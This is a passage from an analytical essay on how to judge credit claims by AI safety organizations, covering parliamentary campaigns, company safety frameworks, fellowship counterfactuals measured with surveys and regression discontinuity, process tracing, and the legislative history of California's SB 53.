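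ControlAI's supporters may not all share its aim of prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would mean superintelligent AI "formally recognized" as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. These goals are compatible, but some of her colleagues may have signed mainly because they worry about British dependence on American and Chinese models, so the count of supporters doesn't show how many would vote for a ban.

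The claim that ControlAI "led to" the two Lords debates is easier to check than most claims about influence. A named member has to propose each debate, so a reader could find out whether that member was a supporter at the time and ask what prompted the proposal. If ControlAI had briefed the member the month before and suggested the subject, "led to" would be fair. But such a debate requires very little of the government beyond sending a minister to reply.

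Amendments come closer to law than policy documents do. ControlAI reported in March 2026 that a member of its coalition had submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, defining superintelligent AI in part as systems that can "escape human oversight", and that Parliament had yet to discuss it. In late July Berger still described formal recognition as a goal, so the amendment had evidently not achieved it by then. ControlAI also says that more than 10 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons back the shutdown amendment it advised on, but its page doesn't report a vote. Backbench amendments seldom pass without government support. ControlAI can fairly say that lawmakers have put its concerns into legislative language in both amendments.

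ControlAI has also written its own bill and invites MPs to introduce it. If an MP did, it would be clearer where the text came from than with any of ControlAI's other claims in Britain.

### GovAI's list of roles

GovAI has held more official positions than most of the groups above but claims less credit for them. In its report for 2025, it calls that year its most active in policy, then mostly lists what its people did. Anderljung served as vice-chair, and other staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act through the European Commission's research centre. Others went on secondment to the UK's science and technology department, and two joined the OECD's strategic foresight unit. GovAI also ran a survey on risk thresholds with the OECD, and hosted a junior minister and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at an event in London.

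An outsider can confirm nearly all of this, but almost none of it shows whether GovAI changed a policy. GovAI doesn't claim that a clause in the EU code came from Anderljung, or that a ministry changed course because of a secondee. This restraint is sensible, because several people share responsibility for such a code, and LawAI's director also gave legal advice on it.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and its donors would reasonably like to know what the policy work changed. A vice-chair who argued for a requirement that companies opposed and got it into the final text would have achieved far more than one who tidied the wording, but the same line in an annual report would cover both. GovAI could describe one or two such episodes, with the consent of the people involved, without claiming credit for the whole code.

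Some of GovAI's work began after a policy existed. For example, its researchers wrote about how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, as the AI Action Plan instructs. This is clearly not a claim to have inspired the plan, but advice on carrying out a vague instruction may do more good than a paragraph in one of 10,068 submissions.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

Safety organizations also try to influence the rules AI companies write for themselves. In a safety framework, a company states which abilities would make its models too dangerous under its existing precautions, and what it will do to stay below that point. GovAI says it gave companies feedback on their frameworks in 2025 and that requests for its advice are growing. It doesn't name the companies or say what they changed.

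METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has the best-documented case of influence. In September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it published the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". A company with such a policy says in advance which model abilities it can handle safely, and when it would have to pause until its protections improve. Anthropic adopted the first one that month.

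In the policy it released on 19 September, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired its approach and for helping with the commitments on testing. ARC Evals published its own explanation a week later, so the dates alone would wrongly suggest that the non-profit had copied the company. The acknowledgement is stronger evidence of influence than any similarity of wording, because the adopter wrote it. Anthropic did have something to gain from association with an independent evaluator, but it could have had that without crediting ARC Evals with the idea.

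METR's claim to the frameworks that followed is weaker. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when both could already read Anthropic's. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. METR may have started a practice that others then spread, which would be a large effect, but an acknowledgement in one company's document can't prove it. It is also unclear whether the frameworks made anyone safer, since companies can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

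### The case for accepting a matching text

The organizations have a reasonable defence for claiming credit when a policy resembles their earlier proposals. Officials consult many people and combine what they hear, and much of this work is confidential because officials speak more freely to people who don't repeat the conversation. A group that insisted on proof of its influence might lose access to them. Some officials would also rather not say publicly that an outside group supplied their ideas. A match between the published text and an earlier proposal is therefore often the only public trace of months of work.

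The process for the Action Plan made citations unlikely. IAPS and the Institute for Progress both allowed the government to reuse the contents of their submissions "without attribution". They used identical wording, so it probably came from the government's instructions. It would be unfair to hold the lack of a citation against groups that had agreed to go without one.

The plan also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that observers had expected a document that wouldn't even nominally acknowledge the risks of AI. If the administration had no interest in safety, somebody must have persuaded it to include research on control and tests of frontier models, and the groups that had spent the spring asking for those things are obvious candidates. This argument assumes that the observers had judged the administration correctly,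 and they may have been too pessimistic.

This explains why good evidence is scarce, but a group that had no influence can also cite confidentiality. In July 2025, for example, IAPS counted the plan's section on high-security data centres among its successes, and said it had discussed the subject a lot in private and had a report on the way. Those conversations may have mattered more than anything in its submission. The public evidence is stronger for the Institute for Progress, which had asked the Defense Department in March to build a pilot data centre able to withstand top-tier state hackers. An official who took part in IAPS's conversations could easily tell a funder, if not the public, whether they influenced the plan.

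## Would the alumni have reached the same jobs anyway?

A placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. The placement of Ruth, the lawyer in the invented case, may meet neither condition, because she already planned to work on AI policy and the ministry rated another candidate almost as highly.

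Suppose a programme reports 100 placements, of which 40 went to people who would never have found such work without it. Suppose also that 30 of the posts would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to a weaker candidate. If these two conditions are independent, 30% of the 40, or 12 placements, are net additions to the field. In general, additions = *N* × *p* × *q*, where *N* is the number of placements, *p* the share of people who needed the programme and *q* the share of posts that would not have been filled as well without them. These shares are invented, but even if both were 70%, only 49 of the 100 placements would be additions.

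Independence is also a guess. With the same forty and thirty, the number of additions could be anywhere from zero to 30. It would be near 30 if the programme trained people for a neglected specialty in which nobody else could have filled the posts. It would be near zero if the people who needed the programme mostly won junior posts that had plenty of good applicants. The second case is quite plausible, because the hardest posts to fill tend to require experience, and experienced people have the least need of a fellowship.

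The calculation also ignores any time the programme saved. If the sixty alumni who would have arrived anyway each arrived six months sooner, the programme can claim up to 30 extra years of work. But an earlier arrival adds nothing if someone equally good would have held the job in the meantime. If, as before, no one equally good would have held 30% of the posts, the gain would be nine years.

### What alumni say about themselves

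Programmes that try to estimate *p* usually ask their alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% told MATS that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The share in alignment work is also 78%, but this is a coincidence. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research, so the publication figure presumably covers just those people, which would be about 38 out of 49.

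Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the answer hard to use, since almost anyone could say that a paper possibly would not have happened. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. A given post would rarely have appeared if its author had spent the summer elsewhere, but a funder wants to know whether the author would have written something else as good.

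Smaller shares reported that MATS had sped up a publication, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Another 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". Only 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress through hiring rounds. The rest credited it with some help, mostly through skills or a stronger record, but that doesn't show they needed MATS to get their jobs.

Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without one, so MATS may be good at finding such people and then counting their later success as its own. There are also more innocent explanations. When MATS followed up with some alumni who said they would have accepted a low stipend, they mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and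 the free housing and food. Alumni also already knew what the programme had been worth to them when they answered.

MATS got closer to answering this question in winter 2023–24, when it asked its 63 scholars at the start what they would most likely be doing that winter if the programme didn't exist. About 24% would have been doing alignment research independently without a mentor, and 13% with one, so about 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway. A further 21% would have been working at a technology company outside alignment. These answers are better than the later ones because the scholars had not yet had months to feel grateful to the programme. But they cover only one winter, and someone who spent it at a software company might still have joined a safety team two years later.

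The strongest testimony comes from founders. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that the organization "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus claimed less, saying that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, more than a year later. Founders know whom they met and what they had planned to do instead, so their word deserves more weight than a checkbox answer of "possibly". But neither can say whether funders would have backed a different group to do similar work.

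Self-reports are good evidence about things only the alumni know, such as an offer they turned down to join or a plan to leave research, but poor evidence about how several years would have gone without the programme. Most people also feel some loyalty to a programme that fed, housed and recommended them, and the programme itself is usually the one asking. A few MATS alumni were blunt, including one who thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. The alternative to a fellowship is seldom doing nothing. Even honest alumni can't estimate *q*, because they never met the runner-up.

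### 80,000 Hours and the plan change

The career adviser 80,000 Hours has worked on this problem for over a decade and has published some of its failures. Its basic measure is the number of "plan changes", or people who change career plans because of its advice. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined a significant change as a 20% shift in plans "plausibly attributable" to the organization, and counted 107 by December 2013. "Plausibly" makes this a weak standard, as "possibly" does in the MATS survey.

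By late 2016, 80,000 Hours was weighting each change by how much good it expected to follow, and had tracked just over 1,500 of these "impact-adjusted" changes. It also checked some counterfactuals person by person. When people took the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give 10% of lifetime income to effective charities, and said they had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, staff emailed to ask how likely they would have been to pledge if 80,000 Hours had never existed, and left out anyone who would have pledged soon anyway. Including people it found through its own surveys, 80,000 Hours counted 115 pledges for the year.

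80,000 Hours put a similar question to 20 of the largest charitable donors among the people whose plans had changed, and 15 replied. They credited it with 29% of the £2.3 million they had already given to charity and 48% of the £12.7 million they planned to give over the next three years. About 90% of the money credited to 80,000 Hours had therefore not yet been given. The organization hoped that errors would average out over many answers but admitted that some biases would not. Some donors might say what it wanted to hear, and others might not notice its influence or might not want to admit it.

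The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that the organization had tracked over 130 changes rated 10 and would now focus on changes rated 100, which moved people into more senior positions. Donors and researchers it consulted typically said that getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in extra donations.

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, then contacted some of the people behind the top-rated changes and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two, according to *Our mistakes*, the organization's page listing its errors. Five changes that the organization had rated 100 or more failed the stricter standard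 it then adopted.

Both rounds covered the same people and careers, and only the questions changed. Most programmes question their alumni less thoroughly than 80,000 Hours did before Cotra stepped in, so their figures may well contain errors of similar size. 80,000 Hours thought it had been most credulous about people who already had ties to effective altruism, the movement it belongs to, which tries to work out how to do the most good. That community often helps people change careers without help from 80,000 Hours. Fellowship applicants who have already taken a course and joined a reading group are in much the same position.

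It had also miscounted speed-ups by leaving out the skills and standing people would have gained in the meantime. Someone who joins a safety team two years early gives up two years of experience elsewhere, which might have made them a better researcher by the time they joined. Estimates from programmes that claim to accelerate careers need the same correction.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours put about one full-time year of staff work into two replacement systems. One quickly rates a wide range of plan changes against fixed criteria, and the other investigates in depth the few thought to hold most of the value. In *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Todd (2021) used these systems to report 188 criteria-based changes and a net 11 new top changes, after removing one that no longer qualified. He also cut his estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018–19 by 20% from the figure he gave a year earlier,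 but raised his estimate for 2016–17.

The in-depth method took hundreds of hours, produced results years after the events, and relied on judgements that raters often disagreed about. 80,000 Hours also couldn't publish the case studies behind it. As of its 2022 review, the organization had not used the method since 2020. In its latest full review, 80,000 Hours (2025) gives no total for plan changes and mostly reports calls, visits and hours of attention. It did hire someone to analyse its impact full time.

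That review also contains evidence on whether posts would have been filled anyway, which is rarer. 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023 and has since sent hiring managers lists of promising candidates. By the time of the review, it had run 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which they had "some search-counterfactual effect". That is about 5%, though more than half of the searches dated from 2025 and some may have led to hires later. 80,000 Hours also counted 15 cases in 2025 in which, it says, a search led someone to take a role that probably wouldn't otherwise have been filled. In each case, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route.

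This is a better test than asking the person who got the job, but the definition doesn't quite support the claim. A candidate may be new to an employer that has a good second choice, who would otherwise have got the post. To show that a role would have stayed empty, 80,000 Hours would have to ask the hiring manager who else was on the shortlist.

For its *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, 80,000 Hours went back to employers on a larger scale, surveying 91 organizations about its job board and learning of around 181 new placements. At the 45 that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about 21% of top candidates. That is a lot for one website, but nearly four in five top candidates came from elsewhere, so many of these employers would still have had somebody good to hire.

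### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

There is a way to estimate *p* without relying on anyone's opinion of a life they didn't lead. Most fellowships turn away far more people than they admit, and some of those they reject are almost identical to some they accept. A near-miss comparison sets people just admitted against applicants only just rejected:

1. Take the application scores from a past round and find the cutoff, the lowest score that won a place.
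2. Fix the outcome before looking at anybody's career. Full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision would do.
3. Find that outcome for admitted and rejected applicants alike from staff pages and public profiles. Ideally, the person looking doesn't know who got in.
4. Compare the people just above the cutoff with the people just below it.

Suppose a programme makes this comparison with 30 admitted and 30 rejected applicants, and finds 21 of the admitted and 15 of the rejected working in AI safety. The programme could truthfully advertise a placement rate of 70%. But half of the rejected group got there too, so the programme's effect is about 20 percentage points, or six of the 21 people.

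Even near the line, the admitted group scored a little higher and might have done a little better anyway. Regression discontinuity corrects for this by using the scores themselves. The analyst plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line through the rejected applicants and another through the admitted ones, and extends both to the cutoff. If the programme did nothing, the lines would meet there. Any gap between them is the estimated effect. With *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the score and *c* for the cutoff, the effect is

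τ = lim(*x*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − lim(*x*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*],

which is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, minus the average as they approach it from below. If the line for the rejected reached 55% at the cutoff and the line for the admitted began at 68%, the effect would be 13 points, and the remaining seven points of the simple comparison would have come from the admitted group's better scores.

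Economists and sociologists have used this design to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, both of which score applicants and select them using a cutoff. The proposal for AI safety is to apply it to scores that programmes already hold. This would not require changing a cohort or sending out a survey, but a programme that collected the scores to choose fellows would need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis, before using them to study careers.

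The design works only if selectors cannot rank people finely near the cutoff, and there is some evidence that they can't. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior safety researchers, the differences between his first impressions of their promise and his later ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had initially rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

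Even with perfect data, a near-miss study would only measure a programme against the applicant's next best option. Someone MATS rejects may join another fellowship, which one scholar in the winter survey named as their alternative. If there were five good fellowships, each might show an effect near zero, even though closing all five would seriously damage the field. The two institutes in the invented case had the same problem with the incident-reporting rule.

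### Objections to the design

The most serious practical objection is that cohorts are small. LASR takes 12 to 16 people a round. MATS takes about 120, but only some of them would be near a cutoff. In the worked example with 30 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval around the 20-point effect runs from about −4 to 44 points, so the data would be consistent with both a useless programme and an excellent one. Detecting a true effect of that size four times out of five would take about 90 people on each side in the simple comparison, and more for the regression. MATS might reach that number by combining several rounds, but LASR would need many years.

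Programmes could pool their data to estimate the effect of fellowships in general, though they would learn little about any one fellowship. The bigger danger is that people will misread a small study. An interval from −4 to 44 doesn't show that a programme failed, and funders would need to know that before anyone published such a result.

Even with pooling, the estimate applies only at the admission threshold, so it describes the last person admitted, not the average fellow. That helps a funder who is deciding whether to pay for 70 places rather than 60 and wants to know what the extra ten people would gain, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist at all.

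The complaint has most force if a few fellows produce most of the value, as many people who run these programmes believe. A near-miss study wouldn't compare the founder of the next Apollo with an equally gifted applicant who was rejected, because selectors don't reject such people. The usual reply is that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may have its largest effect on applicants near the cut-off, even if its best results come from the strongest ones. That is a reasonable general expectation, but it isn't based on data from this field, and Hobbhahn's account of Apollo goes against it. For the top few, the best available method is probably the detailed interviews that 80,000 Hours used, with a sceptical outsider like Cotra asking the questions.

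Some programmes also don't have a fixed number of places. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, may find that 15 out of 100 applicants pass its bar and run a camp for 15, when it would have run one for 25 if 25 had passed. The cutoff then reflects a judgement about quality. Regression discontinuity can still work, because it only needs the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants to be much alike, and people who rate applicants for these camps accept that they are.

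It would be worse if selectors adjusted scores after deciding whom they wanted, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff would then differ by design. Cutoffs are also harder to analyse in programmes where mentors choose their own fellows. At MATS in winter 2023–24, the acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, so there was no single cutoff, and an analyst would have to measure each applicant's distance from the relevant mentor's cutoff. Mentors may also mean different things by the same score, which a programme could easily check wherever two people had scored the same application.

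### Too few people or too few posts?

None of these designs measures *q*. Whether a post needed the person depends mostly on whether the field is short of people or posts. When a fellow beats an equally good rival to a job in a field with more posts than capable people, the rival takes another safety job, the person who would have had that job moves to another, and so on until somebody fills a post that would have stayed empty. If the field has more capable people than posts, the chain ends with somebody leaving the field, and the placement has added nothing.

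Interest has grown faster than places. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, applications to MATS rose about fivefold, from 429 to roughly 2,200, while places nearly doubled, from 63 to about 120. Figures from 80,000 Hours suggest the same trend.

| 80,000 Hours | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Growth, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies listed on the job board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 | 3 times |
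| Clicks on those vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 | 6.6 times |
| Applications for career advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 | 10.4 times |

Vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board drew about 80 clicks each in 2020 and 175 in 2024. These numbers are rough guides at best, because the board lists jobs on many subjects besides AI, a click isn't an application, and 80,000 Hours was spending millions of dollars on advertising, which attracts curious people as well as qualified ones. Its later survey of employers found more low-quality candidates coming from the board than in 2024, and a field with thousands of applicants can still lack people it wants to hire.

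The fellowships also produce many candidates. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the field's shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. In early 2024, MATS estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. The field has surely grown since, but it seems unlikely to be able to hire most of those fellows in a year. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, an opinion post about jobs in effective altruism, goes further and argues that the supply of candidates far exceeds demand, though it presents this as an impression and allows that some subfields may have real bottlenecks.

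Employers, however, have said that they value their hires highly. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports that in surveys in 2017 and 2018, the median leader of an effective altruist organization would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Critics asked why organizations that valued staff so highly were hiring so few. 80,000 Hours replied that new organizations do well to hire slowly, because rapid growth makes a team hard to coordinate. If so, hiring was limited by how many people an organization could absorb, and training more applicants wouldn't raise that limit. The surveys also asked about losing someone already in the job, which hurts an organization far more than hiring the second-best candidate in the first place.

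Evidence from the headhunting service is mixed. In 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that its automated lists took so little work that the main limit on how many it could send was the number of worthwhile roles. But according to an advertisement for headhunters on the jobs site Escape the City, the service is receiving more search requests than it can handle, and many client organizations plan to hire more over the next year or two. The searches described there take a person two to five hours each, so staff time may be the limit for those. In 2026, 80,000 Hours added that roughly half the people hired for roles it searches for had never been in its database. The headhunters could try to reach more of these people, but the figure also shows that employers filled those roles without them.

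The shortage most likely depends on the kind of post. Żurek places it among senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build up the field, and MATS has said that it is limited by mentors' time. Most fellowships produce junior researchers, for whom *q* is probably low. It would be higher for the few alumni who become mentors or managers, and it works differently for founders, who create posts for other people. Some safety organizations also open a job because a particular person has become available, so there is no runner-up.

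Better evidence on this would be fairly easy to collect. Employers know how long their vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise them and how many applicants they reject for each hire, and they could break this down by type of role. Whenever an alumnus gets a job, the programme could also ask the hiring manager what they would have done if that person had not applied.

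## Would the policy have been the same without the organization?

An organization that helped to pass a law has no comparison group, whereas a fellowship can compare the people it admits with some of the applicants it rejects. California adopted a law on the most powerful AI models in 2025, and nobody can observe what the state would have done that year without the campaigners. The nearest comparison is New York, whose legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, earlier that year. But New York's legislators could read California's bills, and national groups could lobby in both states, so comparing the two won't isolate the effect of a campaign in either.

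Campaigns also change their aims along the way. Punton and Welle (2015), in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, excerpted on the evaluation website BetterEvaluation, warn that designs with a control group may not suit advocacy, because its routes to change are unpredictable and its goals change. California's law, SB 53, lost its auditing requirement and gained a much higher revenue threshold between two hearings before the same committee, so "the bill the sponsors wanted" could mean several different bills.

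### Studying a single case

Evaluators of advocacy therefore study one case closely. One method, contribution analysis, begins with the organization's own account of how its work was supposed to produce the result. The evaluator writes down each step, looks for evidence of it, and lists other possible causes. For Alder, one of the two institutes in the invented case, the steps would be that officials received its paper, thought the idea workable and used it in their draft. The other possible causes would include Birch's paper, a foreign law and a minister who had already decided. If a step looks weak, the evaluator looks for more evidence or makes a weaker claim. The method can show that Alder was probably one of the causes, but it doesn't produce a number.

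Process tracing tests each step more strictly. *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo 2025), a World Bank guide, tells evaluators to ask what traces a step would have left if it had happened. Some traces are "need to find". If the World Bank's ideas shaped a country's reforms, the two must overlap at least a little, so finding no overlap would count heavily against the claim. Other traces are "love to find" because they would be hard to explain any other way. One example is distinctive wording from a Bank report that appears in the final reform document, provided the report came first and nobody else had proposed anything similar. Older guides call these two checks the hoop test and the smoking gun test.

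The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an evaluator starts out 30% confident that Alder influenced the incident-reporting rule. The chances in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if Alder had influence | Chance if it had none | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
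|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the subject of Alder's paper | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| The rule contains a phrase only Alder had used | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
| A drafter with no stake says she used the paper | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |

Finding the same subject does little to support Alder's claim, but not finding it would almost disprove the claim. Finding the same phrase is much stronger support, and its absence would matter little. If Birch had also used the phrase, raising the chance of its appearing without Alder's influence from 2% to 25%, finding it would raise the evaluator's confidence only to 34%. Most of the matches with the AI Action Plan are weak evidence for the same reason.

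The drafter's testimony is the best evidence in the table because it tells the evaluator a lot whether it supports the claim or contradicts it. BetterEvaluation notes that evidence this decisive is rarely available. In Beach and Raimondo's example, a study of whether the World Bank's advice had influenced reform in a middle-income country, the evaluators could not interview the national officials despite many attempts. They also found that a domestic think tank had reached conclusions similar to the Bank's. They first treated the think tank as a rival explanation, then decided from other interviews that it and the Bank had reinforced each other.

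The reliability of testimony also depends on who gives it. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, checks charities' accounts of their policy work against written sources and independent referees. It puts most weight on well-informed people with a reason to play down the charity's role, such as rivals, and then on well-informed people with no stake, such as officials who worked on the policy change. Campaign partners rank lower because they gain from a flattering account, and people who know little about the events rank lowest.

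The ranking is sensible, but an evaluator still has to work out each witness's motives. A trade association that fought an AI bill might want to describe the bill as the work of a small, rich lobby, which would exaggerate the lobby's role. Some officials will be polite about a group they expect to deal with again, and others would rather believe the idea was their own. Beach and Raimondo also warn that two colleagues who tell the same story may have agreed on it beforehand, which would leave the evaluator with one piece of evidence instead of two.

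### The argument that advocacy resists evaluation

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, think much of this effort is misdirected. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), they argue that the methods foundations use to evaluate clinics and job-training classes are almost useless for advocacy. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Supporters of both spent years building coalitions and working out policies, but Congress passed health care reform in 2010 and the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

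Teles and Schmitt also argue that successful tactics wear out. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. An evaluator who learns how the last campaign won may therefore learn little about how to win the next. They also say that no successful campaign is the work of one organization, however many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind a law.

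They advise funders to make many different bets, judge them together over as long a period as possible, and evaluate the advocates more than the individual campaigns. A good evaluator would know whether an organization adapts when its plan fails, and whether officials and its peers take it seriously. In *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need to be ready when an opportunity comes, but chance decides most of the outcome, so a group that passed a bill may have had a terrible strategy.

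An advocacy evaluator replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that evaluators can use methods other than randomized trials, and that they already help clients state their assumptions and check them during a campaign. *Assessing Advocacy*, published later in the same magazine, offers a more structured method that scores campaigns on nine conditions, such as effective champions and good timing. The method is meant to support expert judgement rather than replace it.

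Teles and Schmitt are persuasive about the future, since one victory is poor evidence that a strategy will work again. But most impact claims are about the past, and whether a drafter used a particular paper has a factual answer, even if later papers go unused. Teles and Schmitt also warn that leaders with close personal links tend to rate each other too generously, which is a problem for their remedy in AI safety, a small field where grantmakers, advocates and advisers often know one another well. A donor without inside contacts can start with the questions that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, suggests for advocacy groups, including which policy changes the group claims full or partial credit for, what it did to bring them about, and what evidence exists on the effects of those changes.

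### SB 53, from veto to law

SB 53 is a good test because California publishes so much about its bills. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have made developers of models costing over $100 million to train write safety protocols, build in a way to shut the system down and hire outside auditors, all under a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected that the bill covered the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that any California law had to rest on evidence. But he also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so a later bill remained possible.

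Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out in June 2025. The report recommended more disclosure by AI companies, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and an incident reporting system. It took no position on any bill.

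Twenty-four people reviewed the March draft of the report. They included GovAI's Markus Anderljung, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is sceptical of many predictions of AI catastrophe. GovAI and Toner's center could both truthfully say that their staff had advised on the document behind SB 53. As with Anderljung's post on the EU code, that would show access but not influence. The final report has a section on the feedback it received and the changes that followed, where a reviewer who wanted to claim influence could look for evidence.

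SB 53 incorporates some of the report's recommendations and also draws on SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, as the committee's staff wrote in September 2025. Earlier in the same document, they had written, less accurately, that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law makes the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report such risks. It requires developers to report serious incidents and lets members of the public report them too, much as the working group had proposed. But the plan for a public computing cluster came from SB 1047. The law also applies its strictest rules only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, although the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

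Some of the best evidence of outside influence on SB 53 concerns its opponents. The staff list thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The audits had been in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

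Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The staff analysis lists 56 registered supporters, though three entries are versions of Encode's name. The supporters include AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Midas Project, along with trade unions, children's advocates, the University of California and Anthropic.

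*What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, collected praise from eight supporters after the legislature passed the bill. None claimed credit for their own organization, although a senator's press release is an unlikely place to do so. One of them, Jessica Newman of Berkeley, had also reviewed the working group's draft. The table compares four claims made around the bill's passage with the public documents.

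| Claim | Who made it | How well the documents support it |
|---|---|---|
| Three outside groups sponsored the bill | Committee staff and Wiener's office | Fully, but they don't show which clauses the sponsors wrote or defended |
| The bill enacts the working group's recommendations | Wiener's office | Partly, since the audits went and the revenue threshold stayed |
| Wiener and the working group deserve great credit | Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media | Well, though other groups and earlier laws contributed too |
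| The bill formalizes what leading companies already do | Anthropic | Well, as Wiener's office also said it codified voluntary commitments |

Anthropic's claim also limits how much credit anyone else can take. If the law mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing, its main effect is to keep them from quietly stopping and to require the same of competitors that hadn't started. By the same reasoning, METR has an indirect claim to part of the law because it helped originate company safety frameworks, even though it was not a sponsor.

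A similar law would probably have passed without any one of the three sponsors. Wiener had already got one bill, SB 1047, through the legislature, the governor had asked experts for a workable approach, and New York was moving in the same direction. It is much less clear that the law would exist if no AI safety group had been active in California since 2023. Such groups also sponsored SB 1047, and its veto led to the expert working group. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, didn't sponsor SB 53 but has a decent claim to some of the credit for it because it sponsored the earlier bill.

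The sponsors' most important influence may have left no record. For example, they may have persuaded Wiener to keep incident reporting when opponents wanted it removed. His staff would know, so an evaluator could ask them what each sponsor contributed and compare their answers with each published version of the bill.

### ControlAI against other campaigns

Another approach is to compare a campaign with similar campaigns or groups, called comparators, to judge how unusual its result is. In 2026 lgonza and a co-author made such a comparison for ControlAI's UK outreach in an Effective Altruism Forum post. They report that in sixteen months about three full-time staff, starting with no contacts in Parliament, got 125 people to sign a statement on the risks of AI. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign.

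The paper compares this with eight other British campaigns. The three in the table also collected support from members of Parliament for a stated policy. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Parliamentary staff | Per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
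| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

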